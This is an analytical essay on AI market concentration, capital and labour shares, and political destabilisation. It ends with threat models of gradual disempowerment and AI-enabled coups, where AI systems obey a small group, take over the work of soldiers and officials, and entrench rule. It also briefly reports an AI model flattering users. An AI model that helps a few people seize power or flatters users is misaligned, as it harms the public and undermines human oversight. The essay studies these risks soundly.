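Railways are a standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second track between two towns duplicates a huge expense. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier version of the paper on spending shares, argued that the most capable AI models also tend towards natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib disagree. They mainly respond to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, whose argument rests on largely the same premises as Vipra and Korinek's.

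AI developers have high fixed costs and low marginal costs. They must pay for computing power, data and researchers before they have anything to sell. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost more than $100 million, while answering one more question costs very little by comparison. If training costs $1 billion, it adds $1 to the cost of each answer when the developer sells a billion answers, but only one cent when it sells 100 billion. A newcomer with few customers therefore has much higher average costs than an established rival.

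Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs matter only in relation to the size of the market. They put the cost of training a model like GPT-5 at about $1 billion and the cost of running it for OpenAI's users at about $5 billion, against more than $10 billion in revenue. These numbers fit the definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm would spend $6 billion to serve all the customers, while two equal firms would spend $7 billion between them, since each has to train its own model. But each would earn $5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, so both could survive if prices held. If training cost each firm more than $2.5 billion, the same market could no longer support two. The number of firms that can survive therefore depends largely on whether training costs grow faster than the market.

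Goldstein and Salib also argue that a competitor need not match the leader's spending. They cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, that better techniques halve training costs every eight months. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns, because performance follows a power law, rising with computing power raised to a small exponent. If the exponent were 0.1, for example, doubling performance would require about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much computing power, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach about 79% (0.1^0.1) of the leader's performance.

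Goldstein and Salib's main example is V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. It clearly outperformed GPT-4 but cost just over $5 million to train. Critics object that this sum leaves out the cost of the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib accept the point but reply that anyone can now repeat the result for about the same sum.

Meanwhile, the cost of building a leading model has risen. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems grew about threefold a year. If a frontier model costs $100 million, a model of the same quality would cost about $35 million a year later at Epoch AI's rate, while the new frontier model would cost about $309 million. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek predicted a similar pattern, with a few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

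The two sides therefore disagree more about how many customers will accept the second-best model than about costs. A shop that needs a chatbot to handle returns probably will, but a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do may pay a great deal for the best model.

**Economies of scope** are savings from making several products together. Vipra and Korinek note that one model can plan holidays and check computer code with only minor changes, so a developer does not have to build a new one for each industry. They also note that developers may find it hard to replace their customers entirely. A hospital, for example, has its own treatment records, which a developer would have to buy before it could offer health care itself.

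Product differentiation, which Goldstein and Salib discuss, limits how much of the market a single firm can win. One model may write better code while another solves more mathematical problems, and some customers will pay for both. A general model still has an advantage over a specialised one, however, so economies of scope could leave room for only a few large developers.

**Data feedback.** Users generate data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. Narechania treats this loop as a serious cause of monopoly, whereas Vipra and Korinek call such effects "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale. Goldstein and Salib think they matter even less now because developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends far more on well-designed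 problems and virtual environments than on records of users' conversations. Training too much on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began flattering people. Goldstein and Salib say user data might matter again if models learn trades by directing people at work.

But if conversations with users no longer give the market leader much of an advantage, access to computing power matters more, and so does the premise about fixed costs. Vipra and Korinek observe that simulated environments and artificial data replace human data with computing power, which makes computing power a higher barrier to entry.

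Fast following also works only if the leader does not pull away. Vipra and Korinek warned that if models learned to improve themselves, only firms that made even larger investments would gain durable advantages. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed makes this concern more concrete. If the leader alone speeds up this much, a rival six months behind lacks what used to be a year's progress.

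### Leads, prices and money so far

The record so far is evidence against one developer quickly winning the whole market. GPT-4 had a large lead in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people judge which of two models gave the better answer. By the leaderboard's formula, OpenAI's best model would beat Google DeepMind's in about 55% of comparisons and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 in about 60%. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra described the market as fiercely competitive, although they still saw forces that could concentrate it later.

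Goldstein and Salib count four companies that have had a plausible claim to the world's best model at some point in the past two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The lead was still changing in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points on a combined index of capability tests, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

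Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about six months. In late September 2026, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the Artificial Analysis index for its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). That is roughly 12 points behind the leader, though a gap in points does not convert directly into months. Many customers seem to find such models good enough. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

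Prices have also fallen steeply. In Goldstein and Salib's example, OpenAI charged $10 to process a million tokens (short pieces of text) with its model o3, and $1.25 with the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit.

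A firm may sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices once they depend on it. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that several leading chatbots were free, and that businesses built around one provider's model might find it hard to switch to another. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the frontier AI companies lose money, but attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. Falling prices are therefore good evidence that these companies compete now, but a poor guide to what the remaining companies will charge if some drop out.

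Revenue has grown fast enough to support more than one large training budget. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $25 billion and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. By August, OpenAI's figure had passed $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026).

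Competitors also need more capital than before. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion and Anthropic one of $30 billion. Both companies overtook Google, which in 2017 looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had the money, the computers and the research behind today's language models. This early history suggests that newcomers can still succeed, but both companies relied on large investments from established technology companies, and few other newcomers could raise such sums.

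On the whole, the evidence supports Goldstein and Salib on the present market for models, and Vipra and Korinek on the rising cost of staying at the frontier. A change in those costs could undermine either side's case. A long slowdown in progress would let more firms catch up, while a leader that used AI to speed up its own research might leave the followers behind.

### Control over an indispensable input

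Competition among developers helps customers less if all the developers depend on the same supplier. Foreclosure is the use of control over an essential input to keep rivals out of a downstream market. Suppose a cloud company develops its own AI models and also rents machines to a competing start-up. Even if its models were worse than the start-up's, the cloud company could refuse to renew the contract, put the start-up last in the queue for new chips, or demand a stake in the business.

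A supplier can also dictate terms through price, but Akimitsu shows why withholding supply is often the greater threat. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. If the metal gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, for example, making gallium ten times as expensive would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9%. But a manufacturer that cannot obtain gallium cannot make the chip at all. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, though this dispute was between states rather than firms.

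These bottlenecks come mostly from investment rather than geology. China holds about 1% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Other countries could rebuild this capacity, but Akimitsu expects that to take years, partly because an established producer can cut its prices until a new refinery fails.

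Contracts and shareholdings also tie the AI companies to their suppliers. Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024, and an earlier agreement made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Anthropic. Nvidia, which dominated the AI chip market and supplied all the leading developers, held stakes in several of them. Korinek and Vipra add that OpenAI made investors in its October 2024 funding round agree not to invest in its rivals.

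Ties between AI companies and their suppliers or investors can help newcomers as well as hurt them. Vipra and Korinek describe how Nvidia gave the young cloud company CoreWeave preferential access to chips. This made the cloud market more competitive, but it also showed that a dominant chip designer could influence who succeeded in the market it supplies. Goldstein and Salib point out that Microsoft does not own OpenAI outright and is often in conflict with it, and that Anthropic's large investors do not own Anthropic outright either.

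Developers can put pressure on their customers in the same way. If thousands of businesses build their services on one model, its developer can ruin them by withdrawing access. Vipra and Korinek think the developer may want to do this when it starts competing with those businesses. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave a few partners early access, which let them start building products before their competitors.

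Goldstein and Salib's case for a competitive market in models is compatible with Akimitsu's finding of near-monopolies among firms further upstream. They limit their argument to the market for models, say they are agnostic about those firms, and concede that a firm elsewhere in the supply chain might capture much of the gain from AI.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have focused on partnerships and access to inputs. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in June 2023 about uneven control of data, talent and computing power. In January 2024 it opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and its staff published a report on such partnerships in 2025. The Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps companies use their chips more efficiently,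 during 2024.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the AI market in 2023, including fair access to data and computing power. In 2024 it identified three risks: firms that control critical inputs might restrict access to them, established companies might use their existing hold on customers to distort the market for models, and partnerships might extend the power of already dominant companies. The European Commission examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and analysed competition in generative AI. In July 2024 the American, British and EU authorities raised similar concerns in a joint statement. None of these steps included a finding that an AI company had broken competition law.

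Some deals are hard to catch with ordinary merger control because they are not formal takeovers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million for a licence to its technology. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and report similar ones by Amazon and Google DeepMind.

National borders are a further obstacle. As Akimitsu observes, an American merger review can shape the markets for cloud computing and models, but it cannot create a second manufacturer of lithography machines or open a refinery in China. In lithography and refining, governments would need other means, such as guaranteed purchases that let a new refinery survive a price war.

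Economists and lawyers also disagree about whether authorities should intervene more in the market for models. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to limit vertical integration and, if natural monopolies emerge, to oversee price, quality and access much as they do for public utilities. Goldstein and Salib think utility-style regulation would be a disaster, because even experts cannot predict which technical approach will work, so competing firms have to try many. They add that temporary profits reward innovation, as patents do, and recommend leaving the market alone for now. That advice is reasonable as long as trailing firms keep catching up with the leaders, but authorities would need to notice early if those firms stopped catching up.

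### When a commercial lead becomes a danger to society

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of the effects on human rights in the European Union, suggests that the danger is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected have no effective way to have them reviewed. Suppose most banks in a country use one company's AI to decide who gets a loan. Even if the company charges a fair price and the AI is accurate, a person it rejects may have nowhere else to apply and no way to find out why they were rejected. By contrast, a dominant firm that overcharges for photo-editing software is a matter for competition law.

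Vipra and Korinek warn that if many businesses build on the same model, an error in it or a successful attack on it could affect all of them. Having several competing AI companies would reduce this risk only if their models did not share the fault.

AI companies could become very influential even without market power. Goldstein and Salib describe a 2045 scenario in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profits to about 1% of revenue, or $100 billion each. This market would be healthy by the usual tests of price and profit, but the four companies would do about 6% of the world's economic work, and Goldstein and Salib call them "immensely powerful".

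Korinek and Vipra consider a more extreme case, in which AI can do any cognitive work a person can. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and they expect whoever dominated it to gain power well beyond business. Economic and political power can also reinforce each other, since a rich company can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A six-month lead is harmless if rivals catch up and customers can switch to them, but dangerous if the leader can use it to buy up the chip supply, secure favourable laws, or take over work a country cannot do without.

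## Economic concentration across society: wages, capital and bargaining power

AI could concentrate income even if competition keeps AI developers' profits low. Competition also makes AI cheap, which gives other businesses a reason to replace workers. Suppose twenty companies sell bookkeeping AI at close to cost, and a furniture chain lets most of its bookkeepers go. Customers get part of the saving through lower prices, and the chain's owners keep the rest. If the same thing happens in most industries, owners receive a growing share of all income and people who work for a living receive a shrinking one, even if no company has a monopoly.

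### How machines change the division of income

The labour share is the percentage of a country's income that people receive for their work, mostly as wages. The rest is the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other things used in production. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the capital share of developed countries at 20 to 40% for most of their history.

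Using more machines can raise or lower capital's share of income, depending on how readily firms replace workers with machines. The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures this as the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital. In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

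Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function. If K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology, output is

Y = A [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The constant α sets how much capital matters at the start. At σ = 1 the formula turns into Y = A K^α L^(1−α). If competition pays workers and owners according to what an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, capital's share is

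s = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ].

Suppose capital's share starts at one third, so that owners receive 50 cents for every dollar that workers receive. If capital per worker then rises 100-fold, the formula multiplies the 50 cents by 100^ρ. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and owners receive half a cent for every dollar of wages. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and they receive $5.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage | Total income of capital owners |
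|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | falls to 2% of its old level |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times | 4 times | 40 times |

The owners in the top row have 100 times as many machines but earn almost nothing from them. Trammell and Patel compare them to well owners in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so plentiful and cheap that together they earn less than before.

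Wages rise in every row, even when labour's share falls from 67% to 17%. So a falling labour share need not make workers poorer, although it leaves them far behind the owners of capital. But the example changes only the amount of capital. A new technology can also change what capital can do, in which case wages may fall while output grows. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recalls that the economist David Ricardo dismissed this worry about industrial machinery in 1819 and accepted it in 1821. Economists still debate whether he was right about Britain.

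In the past, extra machines were of limited use without extra people to operate them. Machines that could operate, repair and build other machines would remove that limit. In the example, capital's share can fall to almost nothing or rise above 80%, so the dispute depends on whether AI makes machines substitutes for people or leaves them as tools that people must use.

### The argument of *Capital in the 22nd Century*

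In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a war destroys fortunes. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world with advanced AI. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the families and institutions that were richest when machines replaced human workers, and specifically to those that saved the most and invested best.

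The argument assumes that machines will become able to replace people in almost all work. Trammell and Patel accept that machines could not do this in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not substituted easily for labour, at least in the United States. Albrecht likewise reports that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. These measurements refute Piketty's account of the past, but they are weak evidence about AI, because nobody has yet measured an economy in which machines could do whole jobs.

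Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. He disputes that labour's share would then fall to zero, which requires either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital grows without limit. At an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would have to grow about 39,000-fold before capital's share reached 99%. Investors will only build that much if each new machine keeps earning more than it loses in value. Because rapid progress makes older machines obsolete, Albrecht suggests that advanced AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, and investors want perhaps another 3% for waiting. New machines would then have to earn 33% a year for ever, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, capital's share might settle at 70 or 80% of income.

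This is a good objection to the most extreme prediction, but it does less to address concerns about concentration, since owners would still receive 80% of income. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi also doubts that standard models of substitution apply once machines are better than people at everything.

### Would people still pay for people?

Some goods lose their point if a machine provides them. Many people want to watch human footballers even if robots play better. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell examines whether this preference could keep the labour share high, and shows that in principle a weak preference would be enough. Suppose people's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

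u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

In this example, people can do without human work entirely, and machine-made goods can give them ten times as much satisfaction. Human work still receives a growing share of spending as machines multiply, because its supply is limited and prices depend on the value of one more unit. If the amount of human work (L) stays at 1, its share rises from about 9% when the quantity of machines (K) is 1 to 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. By then people have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want, so a concert ticket is worth more to them than many more appliances.

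Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, for three main reasons. First, other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and patented products, and countries may spend without limit to outdo each other in arms. Second, people's time is limited, and an hour with a human performer is an hour they could have spent on more enjoyable machine-made entertainment. Third, the equation assumes that machine-made goods never improve, but inventors keep adding new products, and AI could do the inventing. The original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today because competitors offered a variety of other drinks instead of ever more of a single rival. Trammell thinks demand for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it.

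The Coca-Cola comparison is weaker than the rest, because people may care more about whether a nurse or a priest is human than about which company made their drink. But arts, entertainment and recreation together now account for just 1.1% of US output, so these sectors would have to grow enormously to replace most people's wages. And if most of the money went to a few stars, typical workers would gain little from a high labour share.

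### Who owns the machines

Strong evidence supports Trammell and Patel's next premise, that ownership of capital is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

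But returns would probably differ between rich and poor households. Poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, which contribute nothing to automated production. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1%. Young AI companies are often not publicly traded, so most people cannot invest in them.

The premise that the rich will also pull further ahead is less certain. They have historically saved a larger share of their income, and they can pay for better advice and invest in private markets. The share of US corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Small differences in returns compound, so if one family's fortune grows at 10% a year and another's at 8%, the ratio between them grows more than sixfold in a century. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could narrow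 the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or value obscure companies, but they doubt the gap would disappear.

Automation would also remove the main way poor countries have caught up with rich ones, which is by combining cheap labour with imported machines and methods. Their incomes would then depend mostly on how much capital they already had. Oil or minerals would help a few of them, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

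### Redistribution and property rights

Trammell and Patel's forecast also assumes that governments do not redistribute much. They think redistribution should become easier in some ways, as long as democracy survives. High taxes can discourage people from working hard today, but robots do not need incentives to work. However, investors can choose to invest in countries with lower taxes. If capital is split evenly between two countries and one raises its tax, investors might put all their new money in the other. With returns of 5% a year, the lower-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. With returns of 100%, this would take a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital that countries coordinate worldwide, but they admit that such coordination will be very hard.

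Albrecht points out that a worldwide tax would not solve the whole problem, because savers could also consume their money instead of investing it. There would then be fewer machines and less output, and workers would bear part of the tax through lower wages. This matters most during the transition, while people still earn wages. Tom Holden, an economist whose objection thezvi reports, would tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel reply that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would avoid discouraging investment but would not stop ownership from concentrating.

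These proposals serve different aims. Keeping everyone comfortable might take only a small tax. In the example with an elasticity of 2, output per worker rises 16-fold, so a tax of 5% of output would pay each worker 80% of what an average worker used to produce. Keeping ownership widely spread would require much heavier taxes and would probably slow growth. thezvi argues that a person who has plenty has no need to mind if someone else owns a galaxy, and that the better reason to fear extreme wealth is that it turns into power.

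The remaining premise is that the law will keep protecting human owners. thezvi finds this the least believable part of the argument, since governments have often confiscated property and a government that no longer needs its citizens would have fewer reasons not to. AI systems might also come to hold most capital, either because the law lets them or because they manage it for people who no longer understand what they own. If so, today's rich would not control most future wealth either. This objection makes Trammell and Patel's specific forecast less likely, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary people would keep their share.

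### Employment evidence up to the summer of 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth also rose, by about 4%.

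Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with 15% a year earlier, in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and held steady or grew where they use it as an aid. Base pay barely diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

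But the result depends on what else the comparison accounts for. In a longer panel of firms observed since 2018, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cuts it to 8, with a margin of error from about 19 points less growth to about 3 points more. Whether to adjust for education is unclear. Leaving it out exaggerates AI's effect if something else hurt graduates, but including it hides part of that effect if AI hurts graduates because it can do what college teaches. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they cannot yet settle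 how much of the gap AI caused.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach over video calls, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Occupations exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. Taken separately, an increase of two standard deviations in either measure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. With both measures in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

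The timing also favours remote work as the explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that this relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations.

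Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work, and the gap they had found shrank only from 18 points to 15. The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler look at the junior share of hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young employees up to mid-2026, when AI was more capable. Remote work and AI may also both have contributed. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work broke office jobs into separate, recorded tasks, which AI could then take over.

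Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among recent US graduates in June, July and August 2026, just after graduation, compared with earlier summers. They used the monthly US household survey. TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* puts the rate in earlier summers since 2022 at 6.3 to 7.8%. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

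This finding is compatible with a shrinking number of entry-level jobs in exposed fields, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. Studies of freelancers show similar shifts between kinds of work. In research reported by Bengio and colleagues, demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%.

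None of these studies directly tests Trammell and Patel's argument. If a firm hires an experienced programmer instead of a graduate, the wages still count as labour income. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share of income in US business outside farming recently reached 44%. But that share had been rising for decades before generative AI, so the figure is not evidence that AI has made machines substitutes for people.

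### From lost income to lost influence

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that people who lose their economic value will also lose the power to make governments and companies care about them. A government that lives on taxes from wages needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. Employers need them too, which gives workers bargaining power because they can strike, emigrate or demand better schools. If the money comes from AI instead, the powerful have much less reason to invest in people or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect firms to hire fewer beginners first and then replace more senior staff, a sequence they call pyramid replacement. The payroll data fit the beginning of that sequence, but they also fit the explanation based on remote work.

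The name comes from the "resource curse". Some governments that live on oil revenue spend it on the ruling circle and the security forces and neglect everyone else, because their income hardly depends on a productive population. The evidence behind the analogy is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth is associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resources to make them more authoritarian. The association may partly reflect weak institutions that oil-rich countries already had.

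Norway is a counterexample. It found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy with excellent public services. The state taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad. The government normally withdraws only about the fund's expected return. Norway shows that a government can serve its citizens even when it receives vast sums that do not depend on their work. It also shows how a country can give everyone a stake in capital, as Trammell and Patel would like.

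Norway had competitive elections, independent courts and a capable civil service before it found oil, so its voters could decide who would get the money. Countries with similar institutions have reason to hope they could do the same with income from AI. But Norwegians also kept their jobs. Oil and gas make up roughly a fifth of the economy, and the state still needs teachers, nurses, tax collectors and soldiers. A government that ignored these workers would face strikes and unfilled jobs. No country has experienced full automation, which would remove that pressure. So although Norway is good evidence that unearned revenue need not corrupt a state, it is weak evidence about what would happen if a state no longer needed its people's work.

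Pensioners only partly fill this gap. They no longer work and still have considerable political influence, but they vote alongside workers who expect to grow old and often have parents to look after. Their example suggests that votes and family ties can protect people who produce nothing, at least while others in the electorate still have economic power.

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive after labour loses its value. They argue that people have power either because production needs them or because they can cause enough destruction that others must take them into account. They hope the second kind of power could be kept widely shared by deliberate arrangement, much as people go to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, convincingly replies that a biological weapon threatens human beings far more than a state that runs on machines.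 He adds that a government that feared its citizens' capacity for violence would have a reason to control them more tightly or to want fewer of them. thezvi endorses this reply.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a broader argument. Drago and Laine mostly describe powerful people who stop needing everyone else, whereas this paper argues that even the powerful might lose control, without a coup or an AI rebellion. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, buying and owning things, and partly because they cannot run without people. A ruler, for example, depends on soldiers and officials. The protection people get from this dependence weakens as AI takes over the work.

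The process could begin with choices that look sensible. A company lets AI manage its purchasing because its rivals do, and eventually its directors approve decisions they cannot understand. The government comes to rely on taxes from automated companies and writes rules that suit them. AI produces most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because the voters who might restrain the companies get their information from AI, and the officials who might help those voters depend on the companies' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

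Kulveit and colleagues' argument is qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate reliably how likely that outcome is. It also depends on people failing to act during what might be many years of visible change. Voters could reserve certain offices for human beings, or use AI advisers that are loyal to them to monitor companies and officials. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend measuring human influence over the economy and politics, and strengthening people's control while they still have it. But competition between companies and between countries would put those who exercised such restraint at a disadvantage.

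Norway's voters could insist on their share of the oil money because the country still needed them. People who want a share in automated capital are in a similar position today, but may find it much harder to win that share once their labour has lost its value.

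## Political destabilisation: coups, weakened checks and entrenched rule

People whose work has lost its value cannot pressure a government by striking, so they depend more on elections, courts and officials who refuse unlawful orders. AI could weaken these protections as well. The political system could then fall into disorder, as when soldiers seize the capital or two people both claim to be president. It could also fail in the opposite way, with a ruler so secure that nobody can vote him out, overthrow him or outlast him.

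Disorder can turn into excessive order because somebody usually wins a struggle for power and then tries to prevent another. Winners have often failed at this. A general who takes power with fellow officers' help still needs them afterwards, and they can remove him as they removed his predecessor. If machines could do the officers' work, he could dismiss them. Disorder also makes people accept measures they would otherwise resist. If two generals fight over a capital for a month and one restores calm with automated patrols, residents may be grateful at first, then find a year later that the same patrols break up every protest.

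A country can also reach excessive order without a coup, if an elected government removes the checks on its power one at a time. This may happen without unrest, in which case anyone who judged political stability by counting coups and riots would think the country was doing well.

### What extreme power concentration means

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist. They call power concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, resulting in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". A scenario meets this definition only if it includes acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment.

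Acquisition means gaining power. An actor may have better AI models than everyone else, or more of the chips and data centres that run them. This lead can grow slowly, grow quickly if one developer's AI starts improving itself, or appear suddenly if someone steals or commandeers a system. Some actors can also gain power when everyone has equal access to AI, because they can do more with it. For example, a government with a large security service gains more from face-recognition software than its critics do.

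Disempowerment means that the actor uses this power at other people's expense. A company with the world's best model has acquired power, but if it sells the model to everyone on fair terms, it has not yet disempowered anybody. Stead and Hobbs distinguish political, economic and military forms of disempowerment, and add control over what people know and believe.

Entrenched rule makes the loss of political checks permanent. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and AI could take over those people's work. It could also replace the workers, soldiers and clerks whose cooperation gives the public some influence. Rival states or companies might fall too far behind to challenge the ruler. Even the ruler's death might change little if AI systems continued to enforce his values, or if the country could no longer function without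 those systems.

Stead and Hobbs define disempowerment globally, so a lasting dictatorship in one small country would not meet their definition, however terrible it was for its people. Their third component, irreversibility, is also hard to observe in time. Many regimes have looked permanent shortly before they collapsed, and the only conclusive evidence of irreversibility is that serious attempts to reverse the order keep failing. Early warnings therefore have to rely on the mechanisms that entrench a ruler, such as how many people the ruler still needs.

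### Why AI could make coups easier

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed argument that a few people could take over a state this way. It rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power needs the cooperation of many people.
2. AI will become able to do those people's work, including the work of soldiers.
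3. This AI may obey one person or a small group.
4. The same few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

If all four are true, a small group could take control of a country with almost no human support, even in an established democracy.

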